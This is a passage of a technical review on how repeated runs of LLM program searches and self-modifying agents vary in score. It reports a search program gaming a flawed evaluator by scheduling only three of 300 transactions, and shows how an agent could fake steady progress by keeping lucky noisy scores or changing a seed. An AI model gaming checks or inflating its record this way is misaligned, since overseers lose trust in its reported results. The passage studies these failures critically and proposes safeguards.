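Oved and colleagues found a reversal like this on Cloudcast. EvoX had the lowest average score for a single run, 1.19 (in thousandths), compared with 1.33 for OpenEvolve and 1.50 for AdaEvolve. With 40 runs, EvoX had the best program, at 1.82, ahead of AdaEvolve at 1.59 and OpenEvolve at 1.52. The best choice of method therefore depends on how many runs a team can do.

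To calculate the expected best of *k* runs, they sorted the 40 scores from lowest, *x*₁, to highest, *x*₄₀, and used

expected best = Σ *x*ᵢ × C(*i* − 1, *k* − 1) / C(40, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. The fraction is the chance that run *i* is the best of the *k*, which requires the other *k* − 1 to come from the *i* − 1 runs below it. When *k* is 40, the formula simply gives the highest score. EvoX's 1.82 therefore rests on one program from one run, and another 40 runs might give a different winner. The single-run averages are much better established, because each uses all 40 runs.

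A flaw in the evaluator produced the most striking score in the study. In transaction scheduling, a program arranges three sets of 100 database transactions so that they finish quickly. AdaEvolve's best program scored 21,277, more than four times any earlier result, by scheduling one transaction from each set and ignoring the other 297. The evaluator checked the transactions in the schedule but not whether any were missing. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored the lowest of the three, with 4,386.

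Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the extreme version of this exploit, so a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing it in one run and a 15% chance in three. Oved and colleagues reasonably argue that many runs help to expose faulty evaluators, but the flaw also undermines their rankings on this task. AdaEvolve led even in the single-run averages, with 4,766 to EvoX's 4,255 and OpenEvolve's 4,229. If the two exploiting runs scored about the same as each other, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last.

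A correct evaluator can also fail to measure what researchers want. Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of an Explanation*, searched for programs to solve ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples of a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new case. The search scored programs on the worked examples, and for 106 puzzles it found a program that reproduced all of them, but at most 68 puzzles ended in a correct answer. As with the red squares and blue circles, several rules fitted the examples but gave different answers for the new case, so two runs with perfect search scores can end with different answers.

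In that study, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues measured a run-to-run spread of 1.86 puzzles, and of between 1.8 and 4.2 when the language model supplied a fresh set of starting programs. When the search began with two programs, ordinary Python beat a specially restricted language by 1.9 puzzles (60.3 against 58.4). That difference is about as large as the smallest of these spreads, so it could easily be luck.

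A larger effect held up across three sets of starting programs. An evolutionary search that started from two of the model's programs, and made no further calls to the model, solved 9.2 more puzzles on average than submitting the same two programs directly. The gains for the three sets were 10.0, 6.5 and 11.2 puzzles.

Fixing the search's own random seed doesn't guarantee that a run can be reproduced, because an online model may still return a different output for an identical request. One different output can change which program the search keeps, and therefore every later request.

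### Whether an early lead lasts

Most of the improvement in a program search comes early, but the early ranking of runs poorly predicts the final one. *Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports ten runs of 100 generations on each of three tasks, with a cheap model and again with a more expensive one. The first 20 generations produced 76% of the total improvement with the cheap model and 79% with the expensive one. A typical run improved in only seven jumps.

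They then ranked the cheap model's runs at several points and compared these rankings with the final order:

| Generation | Rank correlation with the final order |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.62 |

The two findings are compatible because the early progress is largely common to all the runs. Suppose that scores at generation 20 have a standard deviation of *s*₁ across runs, and that later gains are independent of them, with a standard deviation of *s*₂. The correlation between early and final scores is then

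*s*₁ / √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)

If the rank correlation can be read as an ordinary correlation, 0.32 means that later gains vary about three times as much between runs as early scores do. Later gains can be small on average and still determine the final order of the runs, because only some runs make another jump in score.

The weak early correlations are uncertain. With only 30 pooled runs, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.32 about 9% of the time. Within single tasks, with ten runs each, the correlations varied widely and were sometimes negative at first. A correlation of 0.62 is very unlikely to arise by chance. However, some correlation is automatic because a run's best score can never fall, so a leader at generation 50 keeps its score while the others must improve further to pass it.

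If a search keeps only the leader of ten runs at generation 20, a correlation of 0.32 implies this run will finish about half a standard deviation above average. Waiting until generation 50 roughly doubles the expected gain, but by then all ten runs have used half of their calls.

Luo and colleagues therefore spread the search over several runs instead of choosing a single leader. A cheap model works on the runs, and a bandit rule determines whether to extend one or start another. When progress slows, a more expensive model continues from a small set of programs that score well and differ from one another. On packing circles into a square, this gave an average sum of radii of 2.536, compared with 2.445 for the expensive model alone at the same cost. Passing on only the highest-scoring programs worked less well than also requiring variety. These comparisons are rough, with only three runs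 per method, but the approach keeps some programs that are not yet the best, unlike a breeder who mistakenly keeps only the fittest bacteria at generation 500.

### Similar scores and shared habits

Some program searches end with much more consistent scores than the greedy runs. Van, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ReVEL*, had a language model write rules for two classic problems. One is to find a short round trip through a set of cities, and the other is to pack items into as few bins as possible as they arrive. Their search keeps ten programs, sorts them into groups and asks the model to improve each group over several rounds of feedback. They made ten independent runs of each version of the problems. Here are some of the results, where lower is better:

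| Problem | Average gap to the reference solution (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Round trip, 20 cities | 6.72 | 0.12 |
| Round trip, 50 cities | 9.80 | 0.79 |
| Round trip, 200 cities | 12.54 | 2.03 |
| Bin packing, 1,000 items, capacity 100 | 2.32 | 0.08 |
| Bin packing, 1,000 items, capacity 500 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

Van and colleagues conclude that chance affects the path a run takes more than the quality it reaches. The lack of variation in bin packing with a capacity of 500 is weak evidence for this, because a simple traditional rule also had a gap of 0.25% and left almost nothing to improve. The results for 200 cities vary considerably more. The gap for 200 cities in the paper's main comparison is 11.46%, which is better than the ten-run average, and the gaps for 50 and 100 cities are also better than their averages. Those main results therefore seem to come from somewhat lucky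 runs, although the differences are well within the normal spread.

Keeping ten programs and improving them in groups may prevent this search from getting stuck on early choices the way the greedy runs did. The two studies used different models and problems, so comparing them doesn't establish this.

Consistent scores can also come from the language model's tendencies. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) studied these tendencies without selection. They asked a model to change a small program, then to change the result, and so on for 300 steps, accepting every valid version. They used 50 differently worded instructions and three starting programs. The programs were written in a simple language with commands such as "turn left" and controlled a simulated agent on a grid. The researchers also recorded each program's structure, ignoring details such as which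 direction the agent turned.

With the language model, the median chain visited about 10 different structures in 300 steps. When an ordinary random mutation procedure replaced the model, chains visited about 143 structures and 270 different programs. Many of the language model's chains ended up switching back and forth between a few programs. In one example, two programs alternated for most of the chain.

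Gurkan and colleagues ran 30 chains for each of four instructions, and chains given the same instruction behaved much alike. The model visited an average of 1.7 structures when told to "generate a program with a small mutation applied" and 140 when told to include "exploratory modifications". Results also varied by model. Across the four instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 different programs in a chain, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced as many as 301, a new one at every step. This comparison is less certain because it used only one chain for each combination of model and instruction.

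This resembles the chains of Bayesian learners, whose languages come to reflect their prior regardless of what the first speaker said. In a program search, selection works against the model's tendencies because it can keep a rare program that the model would otherwise have changed back into a familiar one. Gurkan and colleagues leave open how far selection can overcome these tendencies, and the small language they used may exaggerate the effect.

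Runs can differ in score even when the model tends to propose the same approaches in each. For example, a model might propose a good approach once in 400 calls on average and a better one once in a million. In a run of 200 calls, the good approach has a 39% chance of appearing, so some replicates will succeed and others will fail, and a few more runs will almost certainly produce a success. The better approach has less than a 1% chance of appearing even in 40 such runs. The spread between replicates reflects luck in finding the first approach and provides no evidence that the better one exists.

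The geometry runs fit this description. On circle packing, chance determined whether the optimiser appeared at generation 13 or 438, but every run used rows of circles, the optimiser or both. On the point-spacing problem, the three best runs all found the layout of 5 and 11 points, although a published arrangement is better.

On Prism, the same best score recurred across different models and search methods. The best EvoX and OpenEvolve runs in Oved and colleagues' study both scored 26.256, as did the best runs of most methods that Luo and colleagues tested with models from another developer. AdaEvolve reached a higher score of 26.788, and its average implies that at least three of its 40 runs passed 26.256. Dozens of replicates can therefore agree on a result that is not the best available. This agreement doesn't prove that the models share a tendency toward the same solution, because the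 task itself may make one solution especially easy to find.

A language model's tendencies narrow a program search, but they also make it possible. When Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues ran their evolutionary search on the 120 puzzles without a language model, using the same restricted programming language, it never found a program that reproduced any puzzle's worked examples in three attempts.

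## Repeated runs of agents that change their own memory or code

An *agent* is a language model that works in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. When an agent modifies its own memory or code, the modified agent helps to make the next change. For example, if an agent adds a faulty testing tool to its code, it may use that tool to check its next edit. In the program searches above, by contrast, the language model that writes the changes stays the same throughout a run.

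If M is a fixed editor, *x*ₜ a program and *a*ₜ an agent after *t* changes, the two cases are

program search: *x*ₜ₊₁ = M(*x*ₜ; ξₜ)

self-modification: *a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ(*a*ₜ; ξₜ)

The second form could let an early lead grow. Suppose two agents score 22 and 20 and each makes 80 changes. If each change adds the same number of points to both scores, the lead stays at 2 points. If each change adds 1% of the agent's current score, the lead grows by a factor of 1.01⁸⁰ ≈ 2.2, to about 4.4 points.

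Some agents edit only a written memory. Others edit the code, prompts and tools around a model whose weights stay fixed. A third group changes training code or the model's weights, as in the self-training described earlier. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, points out that changes to an agent's memory and code accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised answer has no further effect once its task is over.

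### Agents that write their own memory

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran two methods that give a web-browsing agent a memory. After each task, a language model writes notes on what happened for the agent to use in later tasks. Agent Workflow Memory records step-by-step procedures from successful tasks and shows the agent all of them. ReasoningBank also records lessons from failures, and shows the agent only the notes that seem most relevant to the current task.

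They made three runs with each method and three without a memory, on three sets of tasks: WebArena (812 tasks on shopping, map and other sites), VisualWebArena (910 tasks that also involve images) and SCUBA (267 tasks in customer-management software). These are the average percentages of tasks completed:

| Tasks | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 54.8 | 54.1 | 56.3 |
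| VisualWebArena | 54.9 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| SCUBA | 29.7 | 28.0 | 31.1 |

ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points on WebArena has a *p*-value of 0.23. That implies a 95% confidence interval at least as wide as −1.4 to +4.4 points, so the three runs don't show whether the memory helped.

The tasks fall into 12 groups, which gives 24 comparisons between a memory method and the agent without memory. The standard deviation across runs was higher with memory in 17 of them, and more than 50% higher in 11. The largest gap between runs was on 48 tasks that each involve several sites, where ReasoningBank's best and worst runs differed by 10.4 points, or five tasks. Without memory, the gap on those tasks was 2.1 points, or one task.

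A single comparison of this kind is weak evidence. Even if two methods have the same true spread, a given method will look more than 50% more variable in 31% of comparisons with three runs each, so chance would produce about seven such increases in 24 comparisons. The direction of the changes is better evidence. With ReasoningBank, the spread rose in 10 of the 12 groups, which would happen by chance only about 2% of the time if the groups were independent. With Agent Workflow Memory, it rose in seven, fell in three and stayed the same in two, which is consistent with no effect.

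### The order of the tasks

In the default order, easy tasks tend to come first. In two of the three sequences that Ye and colleagues plotted, the agent without a memory succeeded about 75% of the time at the start but less than 40% of the time after task 150. They therefore repeated the experiments on WebArena and VisualWebArena with two shuffled orders. On WebArena, ReasoningBank went from 1.5 points above the agent without a memory to 4.5 points below it. Performance fell significantly in six of the eight combinations of method, task set and shuffled order.

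The agents saw the same tasks in each order, so this is path dependence even in Page's strict sense. Two shuffled orders are enough to show that order matters, but they give only a rough estimate of how well an agent would do with tasks in an arbitrary order.

An early accident may spread through the agent's notes. The map site in WebArena sometimes failed to load, and the agent then estimated the distance between two places with the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere. The estimate was occasionally close enough to count as correct, so the agent saved the formula in its memory as a useful method. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent retrieved and used the formula in later tasks. As in Pólya's urn, each use could add another note and make the next use more likely.

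Other notes contained advice the agent couldn't use. In some, the advice was to request data directly from a site's programming interface, although the agent could only operate a browser. In others, it was to ask the user for confirmation, but no user was there to reply, so the agent could end up waiting until its time ran out.

Ye and colleagues tried to prevent such notes by giving the note-writing model the scoring rules for each finished task, reports of failed clicks, and clearer instructions about what the agent could do. ReasoningBank's WebArena score rose by 2.9 points in one shuffled order and 1.1 in the other, but remained below the score without a memory in both. They report that these changes recovered 31% of the loss. They seem to measure the loss from ReasoningBank's score in the default order, since the average gain is 44% of the 4.5-point loss.

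### Agents that rewrite their own code

A *Gödel machine* is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are impractical for real agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests each rewrite on coding problems instead. The agent can change its own tools and procedures, but the language model inside it stays fixed. An archive keeps every version that still works and can edit code.

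At each step, the system picks a parent from the archive. If *s* is a version's score as a fraction and *c* the number of its working children, the chance of picking it is proportional to

1/(1 + *e*^(−10(*s* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *c*)

A version that scores 50% is about ten times as likely to become a parent as one that scores 20%, if neither has children. Once the stronger version has four children, it is only about twice as likely. Weak versions always keep some chance of being chosen, which is meant to stop the search from getting stuck on an early leader.

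Over 80 steps, the best score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of problems from real software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages. Two other versions of the system did worse on SWE-bench. One, in which the original agent made all the edits, reached about 39%. The other, which had no archive and always edited its latest working version, never got above 23.3%.

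The public logs contain only one run of each version on each set of problems. Rong He (2026), in *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?*, used these logs to simulate how the results might vary. In 90% of the simulated runs, the full system's best score was between 37% and 65%, and the best score with a fixed editor was between 31% and 59%. If those ranges are realistic, two runs of the same version would differ by 11 points or more about a third of the time. The gap between 50% and 39% is therefore weak evidence that self-editing helped. The evidence that the archive helped is stronger, because 90% of the simulated runs without it ended between 23% and 27%, below the full system's range.

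### Whether failures direct the changes

Before most edits, the Darwin Gödel Machine shows a language model one problem that the parent agent failed to solve and asks for a general improvement. A rising score could mean that the system learns from these failures, or that the edits are as undirected as biological mutations and scores rise because selection favors the better agents.

Rong He could separate these explanations because the system usually chooses the failed problem at random. If an edit is unrelated to the failure that prompted it, it should solve that problem no more often than it solves the parent's other unsolved problems. Of 145 edits, 12 solved the problem that had prompted them, compared with 16.4 expected by chance. The test had a 0.89 probability of detecting an 8-point advantage, so the failures probably had little specific influence. However, it would not detect an edit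 that fixes a weakness common to all the failures.

A typical edit on SWE-bench fixed about 7 of 58 problems and broke about 6. The simulations were set up so that edits made no difference on average, but their median best score was still 51%, close to the real run's 50%. Selection among undirected changes could therefore explain the whole rise, though this doesn't prove that it did, because the simulations' settings came from the same logs.

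The average gain from an edit also did not grow with the parent agent's score, so there is no sign in these logs of the compounding lead in the earlier example. Self-editing did improve the proportion of edits that produced a working agent. On SWE-bench, that proportion rose from 43% in the first half of the run to 55% in the second, while with the fixed editor it fell from 42% to 23%.

In other settings, feedback can direct an agent's changes. In a controlled experiment, Rong He had Qwen3-4B, a small language model, revise its own written instructions. The model's rate of fixing a failed question was 20 percentage points higher after it saw that question than after it saw a similar one. For another small model, the difference was 7 points and not statistically significant.

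Revising an agent to correct its answer to the current question doesn't always make it better. In an earlier experiment with the same Qwen model, revising sound instructions lowered the score by 19 points on average, often because the model had rewritten a useful line about answer format. Revising instructions that contained deliberate errors raised the score by 5.4 points.

One of those errors was an instruction to write numbers as words, so the model lost marks for answering "five" instead of "5". In 6 of 12 revisions prompted by such a failure, the model wrongly concluded that it had not followed the rule. None of the 12 removed the rule's effect, and two reinforced the cause of the failure by stating the rule more firmly.

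### An agent's score and its descendants' success

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that is good at coding is also good at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that agents with lower coding scores can have better descendants than high-scoring ones, as the eventual winners among Lenski's bacteria did. The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore selects which agents to develop by estimating the success of each agent's whole family, which *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes as including the parent and all its descendants.

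Suppose agent A scores 40% and its three descendants score 30%, 31% and 32%, while agent B scores 36% and its descendants score 37%, 38% and 39%. A has the highest score of all eight agents, but its family averages 33.25%, compared with 37.5% for B's. A rule based only on individual scores would favour A, although every change to A so far has made it worse.

A's design may be hard to improve, or its 40% may have been lucky. If it was lucky, its descendants are scoring what A would score if it were retested. A family average helps in both cases because it draws on more tests and includes the effects of real edits. But a new agent has no descendants, so the system must test agents that currently look worse to find out whether they have more potential.

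Despite the mismatch, an agent's score does help predict its children's scores. In the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, Rong He found that when one parent scored 10 points more than another, its children scored about 6.5 points more on average. A score can therefore predict the level at which the next generation starts without predicting much about how far later generations will improve.

### Five runs of an agent with an editable editor

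In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that decides what to improve next, and the agent can't change it. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made this step part of the program that the agent edits. The rule for choosing parents stayed fixed in their main experiments. Like the Darwin Gödel Machine's rule, it favoured agents with high scores and few working children.

They ran each method five times, for 100 steps per run. In one task, the agent predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper. In the other, it designed rewards for training a simulated four-legged robot. These are the median scores on new tasks, with 95% bootstrap intervals in brackets:

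| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Original agent makes all the edits | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

A bootstrap interval for the median comes from repeatedly drawing five results at random from the five runs, with repeats allowed, and taking the median of each draw. The lowest run is the median in 5.8% of draws, and the highest run is the median in another 5.8%. A 95% interval leaves out only 2.5% of these medians at each end, so with five runs the usual form of the interval stretches from the lowest run to the highest.

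If the intervals have that form, every run of the full system beat every run of the last two versions on both tasks. Two groups of five equally good runs would separate completely less than 1% of the time. The full system's runs overlap with those of the hand-adapted version, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two.

The intervals also show that the runs without an archive split on paper review, where at least three of the five scored zero and the best reached 0.56. The starting agent scored zero because its answers weren't in the required format, so the split probably depended on whether a run fixed the format, as in the Qwen fine-tuning runs described earlier. Without an archive, each new version replaces the last even if it is worse, and a damaged agent has to repair itself.

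On the robot task, the hand-adapted system often settled on rewards that made the robot stand tall. The full system almost always found rewards that made it jump, which raises its body higher. The hand-adapted system seems to have locked into a worse solution, at least within 100 steps.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an agent's history still matters after its task changes. They took agents from the completed runs, stopped them from changing their own editing procedure, and had them create agents to mark mathematics solutions. The original agent made almost no progress in 50 steps, with a median gain of zero over five repeats, but agents from earlier runs of the full system made substantial progress. Agents with different histories responded differently to the same new task, as the bacterial populations did to the same new conditions.

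### Early revisions and shared experience

In *Organon*, Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that searches for better programs and can revise its search as it runs, including how it chooses parent programs and which programs it keeps. On 21 tasks with up to 100 attempts each, the agent first revised its search after a median of four attempts and made a median of 11 revisions. On 14 tasks, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the first revision.

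That timing is weak evidence that the revisions helped. If the first revision comes after four of 100 attempts, the other 96 follow it, so most of the improvement would probably come after it even if the revision did nothing. Ahmed and colleagues call for repeated runs and controlled comparisons to measure the effect of individual revisions.

Organon could undo some early mistakes, according to the logs. On one task, it had reversed a selection rule and was keeping the five weakest programs. It later corrected the rule and brought back a discarded program, which became an ancestor of the final winner. Organon withdrew revisions on 12 of the 21 tasks.

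On Prism, the server-allocation task from the previous section, Organon concluded from its own tests that no higher score was possible and turned to simplifying its programs. It finished with 26.256, the score at which so many other runs had stopped. In Oved and colleagues' study, AdaEvolve had reached 26.788. If both studies scored the task the same way, Organon's conclusion was wrong and led it to stop looking for a better solution.

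In most of these systems, separate lines of agents can't combine their discoveries. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Evolving Agents*, let two parents share their code changes and test results before each produced a child. Their best agent solved 71.0% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 56.7% for a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that created as many agents. It had eight of the nine tools that Weng and colleagues considered most useful. The other system's best agent had only five, although separate lines in that system had discovered the remaining four.

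Weng and colleagues report a single score for each method, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. If their runs varied as much as those in Rong He's simulations, two runs of the same method would differ by at least 14 points nearly a quarter of the time. Cost helps explain the lack of replicates. One SWE-bench run of either method cost about $13,000, so five of each would have cost about $130,000.

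A smaller test, repeated five times, measured how many steps each system needed to repair a bug put into one agent's code. The system with sharing needed 1.4 steps on average, and the system without it needed 5. The slowest repair with sharing took 2 steps and the fastest without it took 4, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the damaged agent had an undamaged partner to learn from, which makes this a favourable case for sharing.

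### How a selection rule can keep noise

Many self-improving systems keep a change if it raises the measured score. When the score is partly random, this rule can produce a record of steady progress even when the changes have no effect.

Suppose an agent edits the training code of a small language model and trains the model once to test each edit. The final loss has a standard deviation of 0.0082 across seeds, as for the small models described earlier. None of the agent's 80 edits has any real effect on average, but each disturbs training enough to act as a new seed. The agent keeps an edit whenever the loss is the lowest so far. Counting the original run, edit number *k* has the lowest loss of *k* + 1 runs with probability 1/(*k* + 1), so the expected number of kept edits is

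1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/81 ≈ 4.0

The recorded loss falls by about 0.020 on average.

An agent with access to the seed could produce the same record by changing the seed alone. Only runs with new seeds would show that the average had not changed.

A lucky score also blocks real improvements. Suppose that after those 80 edits, the agent finds a change that lowers the average loss by 0.0082, a full standard deviation. To be accepted, the change has to beat a record that is 2.4 standard deviations better than the old average, and it has about an 8% chance of doing so in one run. An early lucky score can therefore hold the agent back for a long time, even when it can easily propose something better.

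Noise doesn't explain all the progress in the studies above. From the Darwin Gödel Machine logs, Rong He estimated that score changes between parent and child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points, and that measurement noise alone would give at most about 3.3. Subtracting the noise variance leaves real differences with a standard deviation of about 6.4 points. Selecting among real differences produces improvement even if nothing directs the edits. The full *Hyperagents* system gained 20 percentage points on the Polyglot problems that guided its search and 18 on the whole set, most of which the search had not used.

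The simplest safeguard is to retest the current version, with new seeds, alongside each proposed replacement. The margin required to accept an edit also has to grow with the number of attempts. To keep the total risk of accepting a useless edit below 5% over 80 attempts, each edit needs to win by about 3.2 standard errors, compared with 1.6 for a single attempt. Another safeguard is a separate test that the agent can't see. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the AIDE² system keeps a rewrite of itself only after such a hidden test. This protection weakens if many decisions depend on the same test, since some useless rewrites will eventually pass it by luck.

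On one task, repeated speed measurements of the same program varied by about 5% in either direction, so Organon added its own safeguard of ranking programs by their average over several measurements. The best speedup later rose from 3.29× to 5.93×.
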